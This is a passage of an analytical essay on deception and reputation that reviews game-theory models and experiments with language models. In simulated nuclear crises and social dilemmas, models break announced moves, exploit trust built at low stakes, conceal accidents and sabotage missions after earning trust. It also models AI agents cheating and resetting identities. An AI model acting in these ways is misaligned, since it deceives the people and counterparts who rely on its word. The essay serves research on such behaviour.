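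Telling receivers that the human senders wanted to mislead them made little difference in the first two games, although receivers learned something from playing more. Ending the game right after the fifth round had a much larger effect. In that variant, described in the 2016 version, only 5 percent of senders used the tactic. Strict theory does not explain this drop, since the later rounds should not affect the first five. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that people may be less inclined to count on a naive receiver when the important round is also the last. If so, this kind of deception is most tempting when the critical moment looks like one of many.

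A sender can also build a misleading record without saying anything false. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who leaves secret intelligence unused for a while to appear ignorant, so that the target acts more openly on its own information.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave language models the chance to build and exploit such records. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed its rival and predicted the rival's next move, then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action that could differ from it.

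The models chose their actions from 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. They saw descriptions of the options but not the scores. They also saw what their rival had signalled and done in the last five turns. If the rival had made a nuclear move that went far beyond its signal, the models saw that betrayal for longer, with its weight falling by about 15 percent each turn.

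One passage of the paper describes the signals as communication within a turn, but the detailed procedure shows that a rival saw each signal only on the next turn, together with the action it accompanied. A false signal therefore could not mislead the rival about that action and could only affect the sender's record.

Payne reports that actions matched signals about 70 percent of the time overall. He counted an action as a match if it was within 50 points of the signal.

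| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | +27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | −8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | +14 |

### Did Claude build trust in order to betray it?

Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time when they scored below 200. They went further than it had signalled 70 percent of the time when they scored between 200 and 500, and 60 percent of the time above 500. Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust at low stakes and exploited it at high ones, as Sobel's enemy would.

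These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The conventional military options are only 10 points apart, so a model that signalled border incursions and then struck deep inside enemy territory would still count as having matched its signal. Most of the nuclear options are 100 points or more apart, so a single step beyond the signal counts as a mismatch.

Payne also appears to have sorted the turns by Claude's actions rather than its signals. Suppose a model signals 300 on ten turns, then acts at 600 on five of them and at 100 on the other five. Sorted by action, every high action exceeded its signal and every low one fell short. But a rival using the same ten turns to predict what follows a signal of 300 would find the model equally likely to exceed the signal or fall short of it. For the same reason, the figures do not support Payne's description of Claude's signals as minimum levels.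 If Claude signalled a nuclear strike and then held back, that turn would be counted among its low actions.

There were also few high-stakes turns. Payne's percentages imply that about 12 of Claude's roughly 190 actions scored above 500, and about 30 scored between 200 and 500.

The evidence of a deliberate plan is weak. Payne says that Claude explicitly acknowledged the strategy, but the passage he quotes explains why Claude escalated beyond what it expected its rival to do. Claude wrote that its military position was catastrophic and that accepting the rival's gains would invite challenges elsewhere. It did not mention using trust it had earned. The passage comes from turn 40, the last possible turn of the game, when Claude signalled the deployment of tactical nuclear weapons but instead threatened to destroy cities. A sender with no long-term plan might also abandon its signals on the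 last turn, when its record could no longer matter.

Rivals nevertheless rated Claude's recent signals highly credible 51 percent of the time and not credible only 8 percent of the time. More than three quarters of Claude's actions were at low levels, where they usually matched its signals, so a five-turn memory would often have contained little besides these low-level actions. Whatever Claude intended, its average recent conduct was a poor guide to what it would do at high stakes.

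### GPT-5.2 near a deadline

GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without a deadline and lost every time it faced another model. It won six of the eight games with a deadline, where its average action rose from 78 points (conventional fighting) to 200 (forward deployment of nuclear weapons).

In Payne's main example, GPT-5.2 plays Gemini in a game with a 20-turn limit. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat (350) but carried out only a conventional operation (80). On turn 19, it signalled a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes (725) and chose exactly that. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it said. One of the simulation's random accidents then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war.

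Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation, though he allows that the pattern may not have been intentional. The pattern only loosely resembles Sobel's scheme, because GPT-5.2's final signal was true and its record consisted partly of empty threats. Gemini wrongly assumed that a rival that had bluffed before would go on holding back, which is the kind of error Sartori's theory predicts.

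Having few turns left explains GPT-5.2's change at least as well as a plan to deceive does. On the last turn of another game, it reasoned that it was behind and "there is no future turn to recover". Restraint that makes sense while a loss can be reversed may stop making sense once the loss would be final, and a rival cannot see that change in a record of earlier turns.

The deadline may not be the whole cause, because Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without one across the tournament, and the scenarios with deadlines also described more desperate situations. In one, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges this. He also reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when no deadline was in force. This supports his explanation, but he gives no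 figures for those rounds.

### Credibility, threats and accidents

Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up escalation. He bases this on the three games in which a model played itself.

| Pair | Credibility | First nuclear-level move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini and Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

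The pair with low credibility reached the nuclear level first. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other's signals, but in 40 turns neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The three games also used different scenarios. Credible threats can provoke an attack, as Trager's model shows, but these games give little reason to think that credibility drove Claude's rapid escalation.

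The threats offer a more direct test of whether a good record helped. Payne counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to back them up, while Claude made 34 and followed through more closely. Yet rivals de-escalated at almost the same rate, after 27 percent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 percent of Claude's, so Claude's better record brought it no visible advantage in the short run. Payne does not say how often rivals de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so it is unclear whether the threats had any effect.

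Accidents make the records harder to interpret. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of rising one to three steps higher than intended, and only the model that took the action knew the rise was an accident. This happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Payne seems to have counted the raised actions when he compared actions with signals, since he lists GPT-5.2's move on turn 19 as 1,000 against a signal of 725. His percentages imply that actions went further than signals about 105 times in the tournament, so accidents could explain up to four in ten of these cases.

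None of the models told their rivals about the accidents, although they were prompted to consider it. Rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression. An admission would have been cheap talk, and an aggressor would have had strong reason to make the same claim. Even so, a receiver that treats every gap between words and deeds as a lie will sometimes punish an honest sender for an accident.

Payne's tournament had only 21 games, so two or three unusual ones can change any of these comparisons, and newer models have since replaced all three that he tested. The tournament is better evidence that a model's behavior can change sharply with the stakes and the time remaining than it is of how any current model would behave.

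### Signals that are regularly too low

A sender that usually does more than it announces can still be informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival launches a nuclear strike seven times in ten after signaling "we are moving nuclear weapons forward", but only one time in twenty after signaling "conventional pressure". The first signal is false most of the time, but a receiver that knows the pattern still learns a lot from it. The receiver should prepare for a nuclear strike after the first signal but not after the second.

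The average error is a poor measure of how useful a sender's signals are. Gemini's average gap was 14 points, about half of Claude's, because its errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. But half of its signals were off by 50 points or more, too high about as often as too low. A receiver can correct for signals that are regularly too low, but no fixed correction helps when the errors go either way.

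The models do not seem to have fully made such corrections. Payne found that Claude's rivals failed to adapt to its pattern even though they could see it in their record of recent turns. GPT-5.2's forecasts of its rivals' actions were 43 points too low on average.

A correction stops working once the sender learns of it and has a reason to get around it, just as with senders that add their bias to the truth.

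### Which past honesty should count

A receiver should give most weight to occasions when the sender told the truth although a lie would have paid about as well as it would now. Suppose a receiver thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a sender is a friend. If enemies always tell the truth at small stakes, 20 true statements at small stakes leave that estimate at 40 percent. If enemies lie four times in five at a stake like the present one, a single true statement at such a stake raises it to 77 percent:

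0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.77.

A true message is stronger evidence of honesty when the sender could have gained more by lying, and that gain may differ from what the truth was worth to the receiver. The early Red Orchestra transmissions contained important information, but the Germans had reason to give it away if they hoped for a larger gain later. A true message is also weaker evidence if the sender knew that the receiver would check it before acting, because a lie would then have gained nothing.

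High stakes make only some kinds of statement less believable. In Sartori's model, for instance, defenders bluff only over middling stakes. The danger of deception is greater with statements that are no more likely to be true when the stakes are higher, such as a claim to have a secret weapon or an assurance that troops near the border are only on exercise. A state with a long record of honest threats may still have little record on such assurances.

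Most states have never faced a crisis that threatened their survival, so a receiver often has no record of a sender's honesty at comparable stakes. It can then sometimes risk less on each statement. If the government in the example could divide tomorrow's attack into five steps worth 1 each, and check the informant's report after each step, an enemy could gain only 1 before the government stopped listening. Two armies can withdraw from a border in stages for the same reason. A receiver that must decide all at once whether a rival is about to attack cannot do this, and a long record of honesty in minor disputes should do little to reassure it.

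## Whose record it is: persistent and replaceable identities of AI agents

Reputation keeps a sender honest only if the party that lies is the one that later suffers for it. A sender can avoid this through an *identity reset*, which means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. In Sartori's example, challengers who catch a defender bluffing ignore its next two threats, which is about as bad for the defender as losing 0.025. Suppose the defender could instead return under a new name at a loss of 0.005, and that challengers trusted newcomers. If challengers otherwise behaved as before, defenders would bluff over issues worth as little as about 0.02 to them, instead of 0.11.

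A state keeps its territory and neighbours even when its government changes, so others still recognise it after a lie. An AI agent, a program in which a language model acts on someone's behalf, may be able to get a new account in seconds. It is also less clear who or what its record should be attached to.

### Five possible bearers of an agent's record

An AI agent's record could belong to its account or to the cryptographic key that signs its messages. It could also belong to the running instance (one copy of the program at work on one task) or to the model version (the fixed set of trained parameters that all its copies share). Or it could belong to the developer that trained the model or to the operator (the person or organisation that deploys the agent and writes its instructions).

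| Bearer of the record | The model is updated | The instructions change | A thousand copies share one name | The account is sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account or key | Record stays, conduct may change | Record stays, conduct may change | One lie discredits them all | Buyer gets the record |
| Running instance | Record ends with the old instance | Record stays, conduct may change | Outsiders can't tell whose record is whose | Record lasts only if the instance keeps running |
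| Model version | New version starts without a record | Record stays, conduct may change | All share one record, along with other operators' copies | No effect |
| Developer | Record stays | Developer may get the blame for instructions it did not write | All share one record | No effect |
| Operator | Record stays | Record stays with the party that changed them | All share one record | Seller keeps its record, buyer brings its own |

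A record should help the receiver predict what the agent will do and give whoever controls the agent a reason to tell the truth. A record attached to the model version is fairly good for prediction, because every copy has the same parameters and anyone with access can test them. But an agent's behavior also depends on its instructions and, as *When Agents Lie* found, on the situation. A model version also has nothing obvious to lose when people stop believing it.

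A record deters lying best when it is attached to the operator, because the operator chooses the model, writes the instructions and usually gains from a successful lie. Developers lose customers if their models become known for lying, but one operator's lie affects only a tiny part of a developer's business. But outsiders may not know who the operator is, which weakens the operator's record.

When copies of an agent share a name, lying can become much less attractive if one copy lies alone and much more attractive if they all lie together. The sender in the earlier example, whose reputation was worth 1.8, would give it up for a lie worth 5. If an operator runs a thousand such copies under one name, their shared reputation is worth 1,800, and the operator will not let one copy sacrifice it for 5. But if all thousand can lie on the same day, before receivers can warn one another, the operator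 gains 5,000, which is more than the reputation is worth.

### Why newcomers pay when names are free

If challengers ignored every newcomer's first two threats, a liar would gain nothing by resetting its identity, but honest newcomers would be treated the same way. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out how large this burden on newcomers has to be.

In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs each period and play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the partner gets −1. Everyone can look up what any name has done before. After each period, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them.

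If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous period by cheating them in return. Cheating then raises a player's payoff by 1 in the current period but lowers it by 2 in the next, so nearly everyone cooperates. If players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer and escape punishment.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to pay dues. A newcomer must cooperate with an established player, who sometimes cheats it in return. Suppose one player in ten leaves after each period. Established players then have to cheat newcomers about 58 percent of the time. A player who cheats today and changes its name gains 1. It has a 90 percent chance of still being in the game tomorrow. If it then meets an established player, it risks losing 2 in dues, and if it meets another newcomer, it misses the chance to collect 1 extra itself. Its expected loss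 is

0.9 × 0.585 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.0,

which just cancels the gain.

Honest newcomers average −0.05 in their first period, compared with 1 under full cooperation. Those who stay ten periods, the average, recover about half of their dues from later newcomers, while those who leave early recover little or nothing. The average payoff across the population falls by about 5 percent. It would fall by 11 percent if one player in five left each period, so the loss is larger where agents come and go quickly.

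Distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated would spare them little suspicion, because in a large population somebody cheats in almost every period, by mistake or out of malice. Friedman and Resnick prove that when new names are free, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than dues do, so treating strangers more kindly can't do much better.

In a crisis, the dues may be a war that an honest defender with an established name might have avoided by speaking.

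An entry fee would make dues explicit, but it has to be high enough to deter the richest cheats. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which some players, the rich, care only a hundredth as much about money as the others. If one player in ten leaves each period, the fee has to be at least 111 to stop the rich from cheating and registering again. A lifetime of full cooperation is worth only 10 to a poor player, so the poor would stay away.

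One proposal is to give people pseudonyms that they cannot replace. An intermediary checks each person's true identity and issues them one pseudonym for each setting, such as a group of auction sites. Encryption prevents even the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. People may still use ordinary names, but nobody trusts those names. This works because each person has one true identity to check. Anyone can copy a program a thousand times, so for AI agents the intermediary would have to issue the pseudonym to the operator.

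### Records for sale

Even a name that nobody can replace may be sold. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name, and customers who cannot see when a name changes owners. Names are always traded in this model, and there is no equilibrium in which only good owners buy good names. If customers took every good name as proof of a good owner, a bad owner could buy one and earn as much from it as a good owner would, until the first failure.

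A name can carry information even when it is for sale. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. An owner about to retire therefore has a reason to keep the name's record clean, as Friedman and Resnick note, citing another of Tadelis's papers. Filipovich (2000), however, found in several model economies that trade in names did not improve the quality of what people sold and could make it worse.

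Accounts may still be traded even when sales are visible. Hakenes and Peitz (2004) show that customers who see a firm change hands can rationally keep trusting it, because in equilibrium the buyers are also of the good type. An adversary has less reason to trust an account's new owner. An honest sender whose reputation is worth 1.8 would gain by selling its account for 3, and a buyer who could use it to tell one believable lie worth 5 would gain by paying that price.

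### When a good name becomes worth cashing in

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, ask when the prospect of losing a good reputation is enough to keep an AI agent honest in a market. They describe the agent's record with two numbers between 0 and 1. Its reputation level measures how good its ratings are, and its maturity measures how much evidence supports them. In their numerical example, the amount of business that clients entrust to the agent is the square root of the product of these numbers. An agent with a reputation level of 0.9 therefore attracts business of 0.3 if its maturity is 0.1, and 0.6 if its maturity is 0.4.

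In each period the agent chooses whether to work honestly or cheat, and how much effort to put in. Its effort affects its later ratings. Honest work earns it a fee of 6 percent of the business. Cheating lets it take 70 percent of the business at once, but it must then pay 0.05 to reset its identity and start again with a level and maturity of 0.01 each.

Gatta and colleagues derive a simple condition for the case where records change very slowly. Let *v* be the agent's present business, *v*₀ the business of a fresh identity, *f* the fee, *θ* the share it can take by cheating, *R* the reset cost, and *β* the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. An agent that would work honestly after a reset stays honest now if

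*fv* / (1 − *β*) ≥ *θv* − *R* + *βfv*₀ / (1 − *β*).

The left side is the value of all its fees from now on. The right side is what it gains by cheating, minus the reset cost, plus the fees it would later earn under the new name.

If the agent values the next period at 90 percent of the present one, its future fees are worth 0.6 for each unit of business, and cheating brings in 0.7. The condition then holds only for business below about 0.45. The agent with little evidence behind its ratings stays honest, and the one with the longer record cheats.

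| Business entrusted | Honest, no deposit | Cheats, no deposit | Honest, 10% deposit | Cheats, 10% deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.015 |
| 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| 0.6 | 0.360 | 0.375 | 0.342 | 0.315 |
| 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.655 | 0.570 | 0.555 |

The last two columns add a deposit worth 10 percent of the business, which the agent forfeits if it cheats. Tying up the money costs an honest agent 3 percent of the deposit each period. Here the deposit makes honesty the better choice for every agent, and a deposit of about 8 percent would have been enough. Gatta and colleagues prove that larger deposits lead honest agents to put less effort into their work, because each unit of business earns them less.

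Patience can keep an agent honest, as a deposit can. If the agent values the next period 95 percent as much as the current one, its future fees are worth 1.2 per unit of business, and it stays honest at every level of reputation. But this also depends on the reset cost. If resets were free, agents with business below about 0.27 would do better to cheat, reset and cheat again, and only agents with more business would stay honest.

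Honesty also depends on how clients treat newcomers. In the example, a fresh identity attracts business of only 0.01. If clients entrusted 0.3 to every newcomer, all agents would do best to cheat and reset in every period, even the more patient ones and even with the reset cost of 0.05. Friedman and Resnick's dues are, in this example, the business that newcomers don't get.

Having to take a new name can therefore hurt a well-established agent more than keeping its old name with worse ratings. Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is generally worthwhile in fewer situations when the agent must start afresh, because it then loses the maturity of its record.

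The formula probably understates how attractive cheating would be in practice. If records barely change, an agent that resets its identity stays near the bottom almost forever, whereas a real agent might rebuild its reputation. In the full numerical solution, the boundary between honesty and cheating moves away from the formula's prediction as records change faster. The model also assumes that misconduct always damages the agent's record, and it leaves out dishonest ratings.

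### From markets to threats

Successful bluffs and false claims of strength often go undetected, whereas a client that loses its money usually finds out, so the expected penalty for lying is smaller in a crisis than in Gatta and colleagues' market. Serious crises are also rarer than sales, so a sender has fewer future occasions on which a reputation for honesty would help it.

Deposits are harder to arrange between adversaries, because somebody has to hold the money and decide who lied. Friedman and Resnick see this as a drawback even for websites. Two rival governments, or the agents negotiating for them, may have no third party they both accept. A sender that would forfeit money for lying is also no longer engaged in pure cheap talk.

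The double effect of trust also applies to threats. A sender whose threats always work can gain more from one bluff than a sender nobody believes, just as a well-rated agent has more of its clients' money to take. So a better record of honest threats does not give stronger protection against the next lie if the possible gain from that lie has grown faster than the value of being believed later.

### What agent registries record and leave unproved

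Several groups are now building public identities for AI agents. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single operator controls. The system went live on Ethereum in January 2026. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing it. The reputation registry stores clients' ratings, and the validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of the agent's work.

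The ledger can prove which key controls an identity and which account posted a rating, but not that the agent is any good. The draft standard published by Ethereum states that it cannot guarantee that the capabilities an agent advertises are "functional and non-malicious". The owner can edit the agent's file or transfer the identity to someone else, and the ratings stay with the identity's number. Nothing in the file the draft requires shows which model is running or what its instructions are.

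Gatta and colleagues distinguish protocol identity, a lasting entry in the ledger, from economic identity, a lasting link to someone who can be penalized for misconduct. ERC-8004 provides only protocol identity.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every identity and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They counted 173,473 registered identities. Only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed at least one service. On Ethereum, the top 1 percent of accounts owned 58.5 percent of the identities.

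Owning many identities is not in itself a sign of fraud. One account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred all but 66 of them to different addresses. But a client that sees ten agents with separate names can't tell whether they are run by ten operators or one. If one agent lies, the others may keep their good records, even if the same operator runs them.

The ratings are even weaker evidence. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 percent came with no proof of a payment or a completed task. The system stops an account from rating its own agents, but one person can have many accounts. The typical rating cost less than six US cents to post. Raters also used different scales, so the same field might hold a score out of 100, a yes or no, or a sum in dollars.

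Xiong and colleagues traced where raters' accounts first got their money and used this to flag 59 to 91 percent of raters, depending on the blockchain, as members of coordinated groups. Shared funding is indirect evidence, since unrelated customers of one exchange might appear to share a source. However, the largest groups also gave the same scores with the same labels to one agent after another, which is hard to explain as independent opinion. Without the flagged ratings, 16 percent of rated agents on Ethereum would have no valid ratings left, compared with 78 and 87 percent on the other two blockchains.

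An earlier draft of the standard let clients rate an agent only if the agent had authorised them. This makes it harder for strangers to post false ratings, but it also lets an agent refuse to authorise likely critics. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying ratings to proven transactions and limiting the influence of each person instead of each account. Limiting each person's influence requires some way of telling which accounts belong to the same person.

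They could not study the validation registry because nobody had yet put it into use on these blockchains. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also leaves it out for lack of meaningful data. Yet a receiver would most need independent checks to judge a claim of capability. Even an accurate rating for prompt service is little evidence of whether an agent's threats are true.

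Newer schemes focus on identifying who is behind an agent. In November 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) took in the Agent Name Service, an open standard that uses domain names and the certificates that websites already have. The standard also uses public transparency records, and its specifications are still drafts, according to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cerf, one of the founders of the internet, has joined another project to show who is behind an agent.

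A domain name is a better basis for an agent's record than a free account if it belongs to a well-known company or ministry, which would be reluctant to abandon it. An unknown operator can register another. Xiong and colleagues point out that website certificates authenticate a domain, not its owner's conduct. The sample name on the Agent Name Service site includes a version number, which could alert others to an update but doesn't by itself prove which model is running.

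### More lasting than a government, or easier to shed?

In some ways, an AI agent could offer more continuity than a state's leaders, who die, lose elections and change their minds. A model's parameters can stay unchanged for years, and an operator could keep a record of everything the agent has said. The ERC-8004 drafts also provide for attestations from secure hardware, which could in principle show that a particular program is running, while a government has no comparable way to prove that its leaders' views are unchanged.

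Operators often replace models within months, and after each replacement others must judge again how far to rely on the old record. Foreign governments face a similar question when a country changes its leader, but they can see the change. An operator can rewrite an agent's instructions overnight without telling anyone. Even if an operator could prove that nothing had changed, the same agent may behave differently when the stakes are higher.

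With AI agents, the penalty is also less likely to reach the party that made the decision. A leader caught bluffing may lose office, and the country keeps what is left of the bad record. An AI agent has no office to lose, and if its operator is anonymous, the distrust falls on an account that the operator no longer needs.

How long an agent's identity lasts therefore depends mostly on whom it speaks for. An agent that openly negotiates for a government puts that government's record at risk, because others would remember a false threat even if the government replaced the model. An agent with no known operator is easier to discard than any state or leader. A challenger that hears a threat from such an agent should estimate the cost of building or buying an equally good record, and should not stake much more than that on the agent's existing one.

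## What AI agents remember and how it affects honesty

Knowing who is behind an agent does not help a receiver that cannot remember what the agent said before. Governments keep archives, and their officials remember being lied to. A language model keeps nothing between calls, as Galanis (2026) explains in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, so the program running it has to supply the earlier conversation each time. An AI agent's memory of other agents is therefore usually text, and its operator decides what goes into it.

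The text can support a reputation for honesty only if it records both what the sender said and what the sender then did. A list of past moves alone can show whether an agent cooperated, but not whether it lied.

The record also has to be reasonably accurate. Suppose a reputation for lying would lower a sender's later payoffs by 10. If the record labels 90 percent of liars as liars, but also 10 percent of honest senders, lying raises the risk of that penalty by 80 percentage points, so the record deters lies worth up to 8. If the figures are 60 and 40 percent, it deters only lies worth up to 2.

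Finally, receivers have to act on the record. If they treat honest senders and liars alike, even a perfect record deters nobody.

### Trust scores carried from round to round

Among recent experiments with language models, *When Agents Lie* comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The researchers put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick into groups of five, which played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. Afterwards it saw what everyone had announced, done and earned. It gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short comment, and it read these notes before making its next plan.

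One of the games was the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 to the diner and costs 2, while an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. Everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. Yet a diner earns 3.8 more by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order. Diners also save 1.2 for every other diner who switches to the cheap dish, so each has a reason to promise to order the cheap dish in the hope that the others will too.

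| Groups of one model | Announcements broken in rounds 1, 2 and 10 | Usual order | Average payoff | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90%, 97%, 92% | Expensive | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%, 6%, 21% | Expensive | 2.00 | 2.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96%, 99%, 98% | Cheap | 2.99 | 1.07 |

After a single round, Claude almost stopped breaking its announcements, and the rate at which it broke them stayed between 12 and 28 percent from the third round on. It kept ordering the expensive dish but stopped promising "cheap", so its announcements became mostly true while its payoff stayed at 2.00.

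The notes probably caused this change, because the published prompts are otherwise the same in every round. Claude is less likely to have been protecting its reputation, since the prompts do not mention later rounds and no agent saw the scores others had given it. Claude did see that the other four had all promised "cheap" and ordered the expensive dish. A diner loses nothing by telling the truth once nobody believes such a promise.

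GPT-5.2 received the same kind of notes and kept making false promises in 90 to 100 percent of cases, although these gained it nothing. But in a game where players contribute tokens to a shared pool, its rate of broken announcements fell from 97 to 5 percent over the ten rounds, and Claude's fell from 100 to 8 percent. GPT-5.2's payoff ended close to the 5 that players earn when nobody contributes, so by then it was mostly announcing truthfully that it would contribute nothing. Claude's payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.50, so its groups became more cooperative as well as more honest.

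### False announcements that are easy to predict

The Llama diners nearly always announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. Their announcements were as false as GPT-5.2's, but the lies harmed nobody, and the group earned close to the maximum possible. The agents still gave one another very low trust scores. The scale combined lying and defecting in a single number, with the lowest score meaning a player would "definitely defect/lie", so it could not show that these players lied but did not defect.

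A receiver that knows the pattern can still learn from false announcements, just as it can from signals that are regularly too low. Suppose an outsider meets a diner that is equally likely to be GPT-5.2 or Llama, and each model behaves as it did among its own kind. If the diner says "cheap", the outsider can be about 98 percent sure that it will order the expensive dish, because a diner that says this is almost always GPT-5.2. If the outsider already knows that the diner is Llama, the announcement adds hardly any information, since Llama orders the cheap dish whatever it announces.

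GPT-5.2 lied about half as often in another game, breaking 49 percent of its announcements. In that game, each player decides whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than half of them go. With only two possible moves, a listener may learn almost nothing from announcements that are right half the time. A record that only counted lies would rate GPT-5.2 as much more honest than the Llama diners, even though a listener could predict the diners' behaviour better.

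A record of what usually followed each kind of statement is more useful to the receiving agent than a record of how often statements were false, at least while the sender has no reason to exploit the agent's predictions.

### When models respond to announcements differently

The researchers also mixed models in one group, and in the diner's dilemma a lone Llama usually did badly.

| Group | Llama's average payoff | The other model's average payoff |
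|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT-5.2, Llama announces first | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four GPT-5.2, Llama announces last | 0.23 | 2.68 |
| One Llama, four Claude, Llama announces first | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Llama, four Claude, Llama announces last | −0.10 | 2.67 |
| Two Llama, three GPT-5.2 | 4.38 | 1.53 |

The gaps for the lone Llama appeared in the first round and lasted all ten, even though Llama kept notes on its partners. The explanation in *When Agents Lie* is that Llama seems to treat announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk.

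That explanation fits the groups with GPT-5.2, whose announcements were deceptive 79 percent of the time when Llama spoke first. It fits the groups with Claude less well, because Claude's announcements in the same position were deceptive only 14 percent of the time. If the four Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one in a share *x* of rounds, Llama would earn 2 − 3.8*x* and each Claude 2 + 1.2*x*. Setting *x* at 0.52 reproduces both payoffs. Llama must therefore often have ordered the cheap dish after the others truthfully announced that they would not, so its low payoff came more from failing to use what it heard than from being deceived.

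Llama's average trust in the Claude agents rose from 2.1 in the early rounds to 3.3 in the late ones. This was a sound judgement of their honesty, but it did not protect Llama. An honest rival may truthfully announce an attack, and believing the announcement helps only if the receiver then prepares.

The difference between the models is clearer than the reasons for it, and some of the results for mixed groups are puzzling. In groups of two Llama agents and three GPT-5.2 agents, the gap reverses, which the explanation does not predict. The paper also reports that when one Claude agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents, deception had disappeared by the fourth round. But it gives average deception rates over ten rounds of 44 percent for Claude and 66 percent for GPT-5.2, and even constant lying in the first three rounds would bring the average to only 30 percent.

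### A good name that says nothing about the next game

Receivers can also act on a record that is irrelevant to the question they face. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play 188 games of Avalon, a game of hidden roles. In the five-player version, two players are secretly evil, and each knows who the other is. Players vote on who goes on each mission, and an evil player on a mission can secretly sabotage it.

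In the main series, the same five agents played 50 games in a row under fixed names. After each game they learned everyone's role and wrote comments on themselves and the others. In the next game, each agent received its last three comments on itself and its accumulated comments on the others.

The agents used these comments and referred to earlier games 105 times in their discussions. Ellawela counted the favourable words each player had received by game 20. Over the next 30 games, the two players with the best reputations got 46 percent more places on missions than the two with the worst. The difference was still 38 percent after excluding places that players gave themselves.

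But the program assigned roles at random in every game, so any player had a 40 percent chance of being evil in the next one, whatever its name. Past games might reveal a player's style, but not which side it was on in the current game.

Luck may also have produced some of the good reputations. The agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. They knew his role when they wrote this, so a player who was assigned good roles more often by chance would receive more praise. By game 35, the agent playing Bob was warning the others that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

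In Avalon, an evil player has to lie to do its job, so a record of its lies is better evidence of its assigned role than of its character. The same problem arises outside games when an operator gives an honest agent new instructions.

Like Sobel's enemy, evil players in the study sometimes gained trust by letting early missions succeed, then sabotaged later ones. They did this in 9 of 12 games when the model reasoned at medium or high effort, and in 27 of 76 at low effort. This comparison concerns how long the model reasoned, rather than memory.

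### The same partner or a new one each time

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared memory of one's own partner with a record that new partners can read. Six models played four games in which each player gains by not cooperating. The models made no announcements, so the study can show how agents use a record but not whether it makes them honest.

In the table, 0 is what players earn when nobody cooperates and 1 is what they earn when everybody does.

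| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single round with no record | 0.07 |
| The same partner every round, with the last three rounds shown | 0.59 |
| A new partner every round, with that partner's last three rounds shown | 0.32 |
| The same, with the history of the partner's earlier partners added | 0.23 |

In theory, a record that new partners can read should sustain cooperation as well as a lasting partnership does. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a player that defects against a cooperator gets 3. After each round there is an 80 percent chance of another, so the average game lasts five rounds. A player that always cooperates with others who do the same can expect 10 in total. If it defects in the first round and everyone defects against it from then on, it can expect 3 + 4 = 7.

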